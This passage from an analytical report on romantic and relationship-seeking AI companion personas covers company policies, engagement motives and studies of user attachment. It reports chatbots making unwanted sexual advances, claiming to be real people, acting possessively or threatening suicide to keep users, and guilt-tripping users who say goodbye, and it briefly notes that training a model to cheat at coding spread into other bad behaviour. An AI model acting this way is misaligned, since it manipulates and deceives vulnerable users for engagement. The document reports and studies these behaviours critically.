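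Replika kept selling romance without OpenAI, reserving romantic relationships for paying subscribers and advertising flirting and sexual pictures on social media. In January 2023, users told *Vice* that their companions had started making unwanted sexual advances, and some described blurred pictures that only subscribers could open. In those cases, the unwanted flirting advertised the paid mode. Replika removed erotic role-play the following month. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, has said romance with chatbots is fine if it makes people happier in the long run, a standard that blurred pictures behind a paywall are unlikely to meet.

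### Meta's chatbot standards

Meta's written rule on flirting was far more permissive than the public knew. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out the behaviour that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

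The document allowed chatbots to flirt with teenagers but didn't tell them to, since it noted that acceptable outputs weren't necessarily ideal ones. A contractor who followed it would have approved a flirtatious reply to a teenager, and training could then have kept that behaviour.

Meta confirmed that the 200-page document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on romance with children, which Andy Stone, a spokesman, called erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. But the passages included worked examples and an age limit, which suggests that somebody had considered what to allow. Later that month Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it announced a pause on teenagers' access to its AI characters. The document still permitted romantic role-play with adults after the removals.

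That permission could be dangerous too. Reuters also reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. He had been messaging "Big sis Billie", a character Meta had introduced as a supportive older sister. It flirted with him, assured him it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died of his injuries. Meta's standards did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting a meeting. An age check would not have protected Wongbandue, who was an adult, and he had not chosen a character that Meta presented as a girlfriend.

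### Ani

xAI introduced Ani in July 2025 as a companion for paying Grok subscribers. Ani is an animated young woman in the style of Japanese cartoons, with blonde pigtails and a short black dress. Instructions for the character soon circulated online. They told the model that it was "CRAZY IN LOVE" with the user, in a codependent relationship and "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", and that it should expect the user's undivided adoration.

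No other widely used persona has such direct evidence of who chose its manner. An employee must have written, or at least approved, those words. They also go well beyond flirting, because xAI's character was supposed to mind if the user spent an evening with friends. Someone could instead write a character who adores the user and is happy to hear about such an evening.

The app kept a score of Ani's affection for the user, which rose when the user said things the character was supposed to like and fell when the user was rude. At higher levels, the conversation became more sexual and Ani appeared in lingerie. As in many mobile games, users who wanted to reach the next level had a reason to come back. Subscribers knew they were choosing a flirtatious character, but most had probably never read the instruction about jealousy. Some may have been minors, since Apple's store rated the Grok app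 as suitable for children aged 12 and over at the time.

xAI has published no reasoned case for Ani. The nearest thing is a remark by its founder, Elon Musk, who conceded in August 2025 that AI would overwhelm people's emotions but predicted that it would raise the birth rate, adding that xAI would program it that way.

### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI had been considering explicit content since at least 2024, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* described the idea when the company expanded its Model Spec in February 2025. The version published that October kept the option open. The only sexual content that OpenAI (2025) said the model must never produce was content involving minors, and it gave users' freedom as the reason.

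On October 14, 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. This would have ended the ban that dated from the dispute over Replika. Rogelberg (2025), in *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI, its AI chief is slamming*, quotes him as wanting to "treat adult users like adults" and give people a lot of freedom in how they use AI. Critics objected at once, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reported that he was defiant. OpenAI announced the product before it had advice on how erotica might affect users' wellbeing, which it said it would seek from a newly formed council of outside experts.

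OpenAI postponed the launch to early 2026 and then shelved it. The fullest account is The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Financial Times*. Engineers had trouble getting explicit text out of models previously trained to avoid it. After training on datasets that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. OpenAI's decision to allow erotica therefore didn't give it a model that wrote only the kind it wanted. Similarly, training Claude to cheat at coding led to other bad behaviour.

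The advisers warned that sexual conversations could create unhealthy attachments, and one said ChatGPT might become a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees couldn't see how the work fitted OpenAI's mission. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

OpenAI also planned to estimate users' ages with AI, and internal tests found that the system got about one in ten wrong. If 50 million people under 18 used ChatGPT and the system mistook one in ten of them for adults, 5 million would have access to explicit conversations. The reported error rate doesn't separate children mistaken for adults from adults mistaken for children, and only the first error would expose a child to erotica.

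The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. According to TechSpot, it also said it was concentrating on other products, the same reason it had given that week for closing its video app, Sora. These explanations are compatible, and nobody outside the company can say how much each one mattered.

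In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's adult-content mode had no launch date and that the old restrictions still applied to people who asked for erotica. OpenAI didn't include the mode among the improvements it advertised with GPT‑6.2 in late November. So as of early December 2026, an adult can have a romantic conversation with ChatGPT but still can't get the erotica that Altman promised for December 2025.

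In August 2026, OpenAI launched a separate default for users aged 13 to 17 and barred ChatGPT from suggesting that it has personal feelings for them, according to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026). Elgan takes this as proof that the company could protect adults in the same way and chooses not to. He is right that OpenAI can control this behaviour by age. But under the 2025 Spec, ChatGPT was already not supposed to pretend to have feelings with users of any age, and a complete ban for adults would also rule out love stories that users ask it to act out.

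### Companies that refuse, or stop short

Nine days after Altman's announcement, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, told a conference that simulated erotica was "just not a service we're going to provide" and that other companies would build it, Rogelberg reported. He called the move towards sexual avatars "very dangerous" and wanted companies to make a conscious decision to avoid it. This follows from his view that AI shouldn't seem to be a person, since a character that desires the user seems very much like one. Microsoft probably gave up little revenue by refusing, because so much of its revenue comes from businesses that wouldn't want a flirtatious Copilot.

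Anthropic bars erotic chats and has said that it trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play. In a 2025 study, Anthropic found that such role-play made up less than 0.1 per cent of the user conversations it examined. The low figure is partly a result of the training, so it is a poor measure of how many people would want a flirtatious Claude. Google bans erotic content in Gemini.

Users create most of the characters on Character.AI. The company forbids explicit sex but allows romance, so the person who writes a character has much of the control over whether it flirts. In November 2025 the company stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended chats with characters, citing questions from regulators and experts about the effects on teenagers. Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders in 2024.

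| Company | What it offers adults | Reason it has given |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | Romance as part of a subscription | It can make people happier in the long run |
| Meta | Romantic role-play with AI characters | None for adults; it called the rules on children an error |
| xAI | Romantic characters for subscribers | None beyond Musk's remarks |
| OpenAI | Romance without explicit sex | Adults' freedom, then the need for more research |
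| Character.AI | Romance without explicit sex | The effects on teenagers, for its age limit |
| Microsoft | No erotica | Sexual avatars are dangerous |
| Anthropic | No erotic chats, and little romance | Claude should be engaging only as a trusted friend is |

### Adult freedom and manipulation

Altman defends the adult mode on the grounds that adults have the right to decide what they read and write. On this view, OpenAI doesn't have to prove that the mode benefits its users, just as a publisher doesn't have to prove that a steamy novel benefits its readers. The argument supports a mode that an adult selects and role-play that a user requests, but not unasked flirting, because the user hasn't made a choice for the company to respect.

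The argument against flirting is that it can be manipulative. A character that says it loves someone can use their attachment to get more time or money out of them. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) describe users' experience of this. They interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were about 18 to 25, most of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. They coin the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships to benefit the product at the user's expense.

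Several participants described advances they hadn't invited. One man said that his ChatGPT companion sometimes flirted "on her own" before they were a couple, and that it climbed into his bed in a scene where he had put them in separate rooms. A woman who used Claude and Gemini said her relationship began when the assistant ended an essay by thanking "my human partner" and asked if she would be willing. Neither assistant is sold as a companion, and the ChatGPT guidelines in force from October 2025 discouraged assuming closeness. Participants shared only the excerpts they chose, so earlier conversations may have prompted this behavior in both models. Still, these cases suggest that flirting can emerge in a long relationship without any company deciding on it.

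The manipulation argument applies most directly to flirting the user didn't ask for. How far it applies to a mode the user selected depends on what the character does afterward. One woman complained that her companion on Maoxiang, a Chinese app, turned every subject into sex. When she objected, it replied that their relationship had reached that stage and that sexuality was part of its nature. Another participant's Character.AI boyfriend threatened suicide when she tried to leave. Both had chosen romance, but that doesn't mean they had chosen this behavior. The freedom argument can't defend a character that continues after the user says stop, because the company is then overriding an adult's decision.

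The argument is hardest to apply to role-play that users request and can steer and end. Novels and dating games also influence people's feelings, and plenty of people gladly pay for them. Some participants in Chen and Hiniker's study were satisfied customers. One man picked an app because it would make explicit images, and another participant thought $40 was a reasonable price for a companion that helped with his mental health. We can't tell from the study how common either experience is. The researchers recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some people because they had already posted about their relationships.

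The two arguments are therefore largely compatible. A company could let adults ask for romance, leave jealousy and threats out of the characters it writes, and keep its default assistant from initiating romance. Suleyman's objection is broader. If the harm lies in machines that seem to be people, a romantic persona is as bad when the user asks for it as when the assistant initiates it, and a company has to rule out both.

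### How companies gender and sell companions

In companion apps, gender is often a selling point. The analytics firm Appfigures found that 17 per cent of the companion apps it counted in 2025 had "girlfriend" in their names and 4 per cent had "boyfriend" or "fantasy". Chen and Hiniker cite research that found companion platforms using glamorised language and hypersexualised avatars to make their chatbots attractive. xAI launched Ani first and later added a male companion, Valentine. Musk said Valentine's personality drew on Edward Cullen of *Twilight* and Christian Grey of *Fifty Shades of Grey*, both brooding, controlling heroes of romances read mostly by women.

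App names and launch dates show whom companies expect to buy their products, but the people who use them can be different. Half of the participants in Chen and Hiniker's study were women, and most of those women described male companions. Some of these companions were possessive. The Character.AI boyfriend who threatened suicide had also told his girlfriend not to wear a dress to a party, and another woman's companion expressed so much resentment of her human boyfriend that she began calling the boyfriend her best friend. Ani is jealous too, and 16 people are too few for a comparison, so these examples don't establish that companies write adoring women for men and controlling men for women.

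Flirtatious chatbots have also been marketed with real people's likenesses. In August 2025, Reuters found dozens on Meta's platforms that imitated celebrities without their permission. The celebrities included Taylor Swift, Anne Hathaway and Scarlett Johansson, who had objected to Sky a year earlier. Users had made many of the chatbots, but a Meta employee had made at least three.

The label a company gives a character also affects what a user has agreed to. Someone who downloads an app with "girlfriend" in its name expects endearments, but the same messages from a "big sis" character are unsolicited advances.

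### Evidence of an engagement motive

Replika charged for romance, so it earned money when people wanted more of it, which is direct evidence of a commercial motive. Its prices don't show that anyone designed the companions to make unwanted advances in order to sell subscriptions. The blurred pictures suggest that someone did, but that evidence comes from users' complaints.

Ani's instructions and affection score show that xAI built the character to demand attention and reward users for giving it. The evidence for why xAI did this comes from people who spoke to *The Washington Post*, which reported in February 2026 that Musk had championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to Grok. If that is right, Ani closely fitted the company's target, though the report doesn't prove that the target led xAI to create Ani.

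Meta's standards record what the company allowed but not why. Two people told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded managers for being too cautious about companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. His complaints suggest that he wanted livelier products, probably to increase engagement, but the public passages of the standards don't mention engagement.

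OpenAI's motive is the hardest to determine. When an interviewer asked Altman in August 2025 for a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning, he answered that OpenAI hadn't "put a sexbot avatar in ChatGPT yet". He evidently thought one would help the company grow. Two months later he announced the erotica and, in the same post, promised a more human-like ChatGPT for those who wanted it, "not because we are usage-maxxing". That month's Code Orange memo set a target for daily users, but no reporter covering it has said that erotica was part of the plan. In Rogelberg's *Fortune* article on Microsoft's refusal, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that consumers had shown demand for erotic content and that OpenAI was operating "somewhat like a social media company". The investors who saw little upside evidently doubted that the demand was worth much.

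Chen and Hiniker infer the profit motive from how companions behave and from the fact that companies sell them. One participant's account came closest to connecting that behavior to sales. When she argued with her AI boyfriend on BIMOBIMO, he would block her, and winning him back used up her free messages, after which she had to pay. The company may have planned this to sell more messages, or the model could have learned it from romantic fiction, where jealous lovers often storm off. The character's instructions, or a record of how the company tested it, would help show which explanation is right.

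## Do warm and relationship-seeking personas make people attached?

A persona's effects on users don't depend on why a company chose it, so researchers can test them without seeing internal documents. They can randomly assign people to assistants with different manners and compare how attached they become. Two large trials have done this over about a month.

### Making a model more or less relationship-seeking

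Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closest to isolating the persona. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose internal workings outsiders can inspect and alter. As the model writes, it represents the conversation as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a steering vector, another list of numbers, which pushes the activations towards relationship-seeking behaviour when added to them:

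new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers used five settings of λ between −1 and +1. At 0, the model behaves as usual. At +1, they add the full vector, which makes the model its most relationship-seeking, and at −1 they subtract it, which makes the model cold and formal.

Besides warmth, the vector increased humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the relationship. At a high setting, the model might tell the learner driver that it remembers being nervous too and can't wait to hear about the retest. A system prompt could produce a similar reply, but users can persuade a model to ignore its instructions, and it is hard to strengthen a prompt by a measured amount. In a preliminary test with 297 people, replies seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose and stayed about as coherent.

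In the main trial, 2,028 British adults, selected to match the census, talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomly assigned each person a setting of λ, emotional or political subjects to discuss, and a model that either did or did not remember earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and returned for the final questions a month later.

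The main measure of attachment was how sad people felt each week when their conversations ended. The table compares everyone who had a positive setting with everyone who had a negative one.

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Difference with a relationship-seeking model |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | No significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
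| Relying on the model | +2.7 |
| Comfort sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The relationship-seeking persona increased attachment on every rating, but not by much. Average sadness was in the 40s, so a six-point difference is noticeable across a group but small for any individual. A company that made an ordinary assistant friendlier would probably see a smaller effect, because the table compares warm models with deliberately cold ones.

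Attachment peaked at +0.5 on the relationship-seeking scale and was lower at +1, where people also liked the model less, so even a company that wanted attached users could make its model too relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues suggest that heavy displays of emotion from a machine put people off. They also scored 100 leading models on the same kind of behaviour and estimated that the typical 2025 release was at about +0.28. If the scale carries over from Llama to other models, making a typical 2025 assistant slightly more relationship-seeking would have moved it closer to the point where attachment was highest.

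In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the lead had shrunk to 4 points. A company that ran a one-day A/B test would see the 11-point lead but miss its decline. Meanwhile, attachment grew. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about two points a week with all the models, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones.

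The researchers interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. They classified 23 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional subjects.

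"Wanting" may be too strong for what the trial measured. The sadness rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and someone can be sad on the last day of a job they no longer enjoy. The schedule also fixed how often people talked to the model, so the trial can't show whether attached people would have chosen to come back more often.

The trial's one behavioural test gave weaker support than the ratings. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 per cent did. The rate was highest for moderately relationship-seeking models, but it didn't differ significantly between warm and cold models overall. People who had talked to a model for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as those who had talked to one only once, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to these groups.

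The topic of conversation sometimes mattered more than the persona. Discussing emotional subjects instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times the persona's effect, while a memory of earlier chats mostly made no difference. Because people choose their own subjects in ordinary use, this is evidence against blaming attachment on the company's design alone.

After a month, the relationship-seeking models had not measurably helped or harmed people's emotional or social health. People's mood improved a little more after talking to a warm model than a cold one, but this advantage faded over the month.

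### A month with ChatGPT

The second trial tested a commercial assistant, and its results are harder to reconcile with the idea that warmth makes people attached. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. One group typed to the ordinary version, another spoke to a neutral, professional voice, and a third spoke to an engaging voice that was more expressive in tone and wording. The researchers also assigned people to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

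The study measured emotional dependence, including distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average after the first week was 1.45, so most participants weren't strongly attached.

People used ChatGPT longest when it had the expressive, engaging voice, at 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. But when Fang and colleagues compared people who had spent the same amount of time with it, those with the engaging voice were the least dependent and those who typed were the most. Dependence was only slightly lower than with text, by an estimated 0.11 for the engaging voice and 0.07 for the neutral one, and this advantage faded among heavy users.

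However, an automated check found empathy more often in ChatGPT's typed messages (47 per cent) than in those of the engaging voice (43 per cent) or the neutral voice (29 per cent). Typing is also more private, which may explain why people disclosed more about themselves that way. Comparing the two voices tells us more about the effect of warmth, and the warmer voice seems to have done no worse. As people used it more, the neutral voice, rather than the engaging one, was associated with less socialising and more compulsive use than text.

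Comparing people who talked for the same amount of time also removes part of the voice's effect if an engaging voice creates dependence by keeping people in the conversation. The voice did affect how long people talked.

Heavy users ended the month lonelier, more dependent on ChatGPT and less sociable, even after accounting for how they had started. This doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to use ChatGPT heavily, and people who talked to it for longer differed from the others in ways that could explain the result. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, and her scores from the start of the month wouldn't reflect the breakup. Someone who was already becoming dependent on ChatGPT would also use it more as a result.

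The average participant became slightly less lonely during the trial, but everyone used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of the holidays or the season.

Longer studies suggest that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a summary published by an app maker, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Those who used social chatbots more tended to become lonelier, and lonelier people tended to start using them more. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also found links in both directions. Knowing which came first helps identify the cause, but something else, such as losing a job, could still cause both. A trial that randomly assigned some people to talk to a chatbot for five minutes a day and others for forty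 would give much better evidence, though most ethics boards would have concerns about it.

### When users say goodbye

Companion apps are a more extreme case, because many of their characters object when users try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports the audit behind De Freitas's claim about manipulative goodbyes. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations on six popular apps. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers classified the reply.

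On five of the apps, an average of 37 per cent of replies were manipulative by the study's criteria. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31 per cent and Character.AI at 26.5 per cent. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none, so an app can evidently offer company without manipulative replies.

The criteria for manipulation were broad. In the most common type of reply, the character complained that the user was leaving too soon, which a human friend might do without anyone calling it manipulation. Users write many of the characters on some of these apps, so the company may not have written the clingy ones. But the replies came after only four exchanges in a new conversation, so they show how the characters would behave with a new user.

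To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six randomly chosen replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app, 0 to 100 |
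|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| There is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking for longer. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is so large because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost no messages. The most effective reply extended conversations by less than a minute and a half.

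People don't seem to have stayed those extra seconds out of affection. The hint that there was something left to say kept them writing by making them curious, and the other replies worked partly by making them angry enough to answer back. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were being polite. The experiment is good evidence that a persona can delay someone's exit, but it didn't measure attachment.

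The needy reply gained the least time of the five and made people much more inclined to quit, so a company that cared about return rates would have reason to avoid it. The curiosity hook gained the most time without increasing people's intention to quit. A company that tested the replies by either session length or complaints would therefore choose it, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell.

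### The wish to give care

In his 2026 paper on companions, De Freitas proposes a reason why needy messages might work better on people who already have a bond. Psychologists distinguish the attachment system, which leads people to seek comfort when distressed, from the caregiving system, which leads them to comfort others. People can become attached to a celebrity, but a celebrity can't ask a particular fan for help. An AI companion can engage both systems by responding to a user's troubles in one message and saying it is lonely in the next.

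A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and also abandons a character that appears to need them. De Freitas thinks this could draw people away from friends and family, as they care for the companion instead. He suspects that adolescents, and older people who have lost relatives or pets, are especially susceptible.

Researchers could test two predictions of the theory. First, if an experiment makes people more attached to an AI companion, for example through weeks of conversation, the companion's needy farewells should keep them talking longer. Second, users' feelings of responsibility for the AI should help explain why some of them see less of other people, even after accounting for the comfort they get from it.

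The evidence for the theory is thin so far. Guilt explained none of the effect in the Jessie experiment, which counts against the theory unless 15 minutes is too short to feel responsible for anyone. A follow-up found that 5 minutes of conversation made people as susceptible as 15, but it tested only the curiosity hook, about which the theory makes no prediction. In the theory's favor, some participants comforted Jessie, and one told her to take care of herself. Chen and Hiniker also found that companions asked for care from the young adults they interviewed, who had been in these relationships for much longer than 15 minutes. The theory is plausible for such people, but no experiment has yet tested it on them.

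### How many people are attached?

OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users show heightened attachment in a given week, which is still the best-known figure for a general assistant. The company can count only people who express their attachment in writing. The share over a year could be higher, because different people may do so in different weeks.

Anthropic has published more detail about Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Their scale for attachment had four levels:

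- None meant a working relationship without emotional attachment.
- Mild meant that the user enjoyed the routine but didn't depend on it for self-worth.
- Moderate meant a strong bond that replaced human relationships, as when a user says that Claude understands them better than anyone.
- Severe meant that the user's identity had become bound up with the AI.

They analysed 4,150 conversations at the moderate and severe levels, which would be just under 0.3 per cent of the total. This isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figure, because one devoted user can have dozens of conversations in a week. The classifier also assessed each conversation separately, so it would have missed a bond that the user didn't mention in that conversation.

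The most common role in these conversations was substitute therapist, and romantic partner was also common. Users were mostly attached to Claude itself, and less often to characters they had created. This suggests that people can become attached to a default persona and don't need a girlfriend character. But some users had done a lot to build the relationship themselves, by naming the AI, setting anniversary dates and keeping files of shared memories so that the relationship would survive from one chat to the next.

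Anthropic tells Claude not to encourage people to keep talking and trains it to discourage romantic role-play, but a few people still became attached to it. Nobody can say whether Anthropic's restraint made attachment rarer without the same figures for a warmer assistant. Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts so that other companies could run the same analysis, which would be an easy way to find out.

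Using AI for company is far more common than these signs of attachment. In the survey Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial, 33 per cent of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly with general assistants, and 4 per cent did so every day. This use does not by itself show attachment, but the 0.15 per cent figure may miss people who are fond of an AI and don't tell it.

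Some of the difference may come from users themselves. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions talk once a week to a chatbot with no particular character. By the third week, they had come to see it more like their own companion. The study had no comparison group of people without companions and measured perceptions more than distress, but it suggests that people can carry a way of relating to AI from one persona to another. Fang and colleagues also found that people who had used companion apps before depended more on ChatGPT.

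### Grief after a persona changes

When a company changes a persona, users' reactions can reveal bonds they hadn't mentioned before. The account, app and company stay the same, so users who mourn the change presumably miss the character's manner or something they did with it.

The clearest early case of attachment came in February 2023, when Replika removed erotic role-play. Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about minors, but the change also affected adults in other countries, some of whom felt that their partner had rejected them. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which De Freitas and colleagues compared this event with the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, classifying 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change.

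| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Posts about loss that also mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | 13% | 38% | about 20% |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | 20% | 33% | about 15% |

People wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. The stronger reaction to Replika's change fits the idea that a persona built for intimacy creates stronger bonds. But Replika also attracts people who are looking for intimacy, and its subscribers had lost a feature they paid for. Some of the anger at OpenAI was also about losing a tool that people worked with, and the same was true when the company retired GPT-4o for good.

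In a survey from the same research, Replika users said they would be about as disappointed to lose their companion as to lose a favourite app, car or game character, but they expected to mourn the companion more than anything else except a beloved pet. They also said they felt closer to the companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships, according to De Freitas.

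These are people's predictions about themselves, and the posts come from Reddit users, who are probably more devoted than most. De Freitas, quoted by Boles, conceded that the most upset might be people with fewer friends offline, though he suspects that the apps' design contributes too. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) similarly notes that interviews with people who had lost companions explain what the loss is like but not how common it is or what caused it. The grief is good evidence that some people had formed real bonds, but because the studies begin when the persona is taken away, they can't establish that its warmth created those bonds.

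### Relief from loneliness

Many users say AI companions make them feel better, and experiments partly support this. De Freitas describes his own earlier research, in which a short conversation with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. People felt better mainly because they felt heard. The benefit recurred each day for a week but didn't build up.

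Other findings are mixed. In a six-week study, college students who used a wellness companion reported better wellbeing and felt more connected to their university than students who didn't. In another study, 3 per cent of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. But in a study of daily texting, texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. The human pairs had briefly met beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

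These personas can bring people relief and still make them attached, because comfort is one of the main reasons anyone becomes attached to anything. That relief is evidence against the assumption that attachment must be harmful. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI can give people security and support, and he worries more about what happens when a company changes the product. The month-long British trial is less encouraging than the short experiments. Its relationship-seeking model briefly improved people's mood but didn't improve their social health, so a warm persona may well help someone get through a bad evening without making them any less lonely by the end of the month.

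### Is it really attachment?

The most direct challenge to all this evidence is a review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, the reviewers accepted that people form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but concluded that the studies didn't establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They found a wide range of involvement instead.

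Whether this contradicts the steering-vector trial depends on what attachment means. If it means an emotional bond, indicated by sadness at separation, the trial shows that a persona can strengthen it. Psychologists often use a stricter definition, in which an attachment figure is someone a person stays close to, misses when apart, turns to when distressed, and relies on for the confidence to go out and do other things.

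De Freitas argues that AI companions meet all four conditions, though he admits that the evidence for the last is tentative. His evidence also comes from different groups of people: interviews with 14 Replika users for closeness, Reddit posts for distress, and experiments with other participants for comfort. It is therefore unclear whether many individual users meet all four. The review's position is better supported under the strict definition.

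The questionnaires add to the difficulty because many adapt scales for addiction to phones or social media. According to the scoping review of mental health harms, some of them mix emotional dependence with reliance on a useful tool. A programmer who would be upset to lose ChatGPT before a deadline could score highly without feeling anything for it. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) identified eight studies of emotional dependence on AI, only three of which measured it as a relationship. One of the three found that people who saw their AI as warm had more problematic use, but attachment may also lead people to see an AI as warm.

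The word "addiction" needs similar care. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study of online posts in which people reported anxiety when they tried to quit, constant thoughts about the chatbot and damage to their work or relationships. One had chest pain when not chatting. These people clearly had a problem, but AI addiction isn't a clinical diagnosis, and emotional attachment was only one of three patterns in the posts, along with fantasy role-play and endless questions. A persona with no warmth could presumably still keep someone asking questions.

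Researchers could test attachment more strictly by randomly assigning people a warm or a cool assistant for several months, then putting them under mild stress and having either their own assistant or an unfamiliar one send the same reassuring message. If the message calmed people more when it came from their own assistant, and this difference was larger in the warm group, the warm persona would have created something close to what psychologists call attachment.

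## Can users, lawmakers or courts change the default?

Anyone who finds ChatGPT too warm or too cold can change its manner in the settings, but only for their own account. To change the default for new users, someone has to persuade or force the company to do it.

### ChatGPT's settings

Users can replace ChatGPT's default personality with a Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical one. OpenAI says these change ChatGPT's style but not its abilities or safety rules, and it shows how ChatGPT would answer the same messages with each. In one example, a user says that someone read their message an hour ago and asks if they are overthinking it. With the Efficient personality, ChatGPT replies, "You are assuming intent from silence." With the Friendly one, it says the user is probably overthinking it, but that this is not a moral failing.

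People who never open the menu get a fairly warm default persona, although OpenAI calls it "clear and neutral". In the same example, the default starts by reassuring the user that it is totally normal to spiral, and elsewhere it uses a rocket emoji when replying to a request for a space game.

On December 19, 2025, OpenAI added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists that users can set to more, less or default, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that turning warmth down should make the tone more neutral without making the answer shorter or less complete, so the learner driver could get the cool reply about retests without losing any information.

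TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* describes a test in which the reviewer told ChatGPT that Christmas was a few days away. On the warmest settings, ChatGPT recommended good music and an extra biscuit, while on the coolest it sounded to the reviewer like a line manager. Both replies ended by asking whether the user was looking forward to the holiday. The test used only one message, but it suggests that users can turn down the warmth and still get a question that invites them to keep chatting.

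Other assistants have comparable but less direct settings. Anthropic gave Claude preset styles such as Concise and Formal in 2024, and Microsoft added an optional "Real Talk" style to Copilot in 2025 that is meant to challenge users more.

### How a little-used setting changed the default

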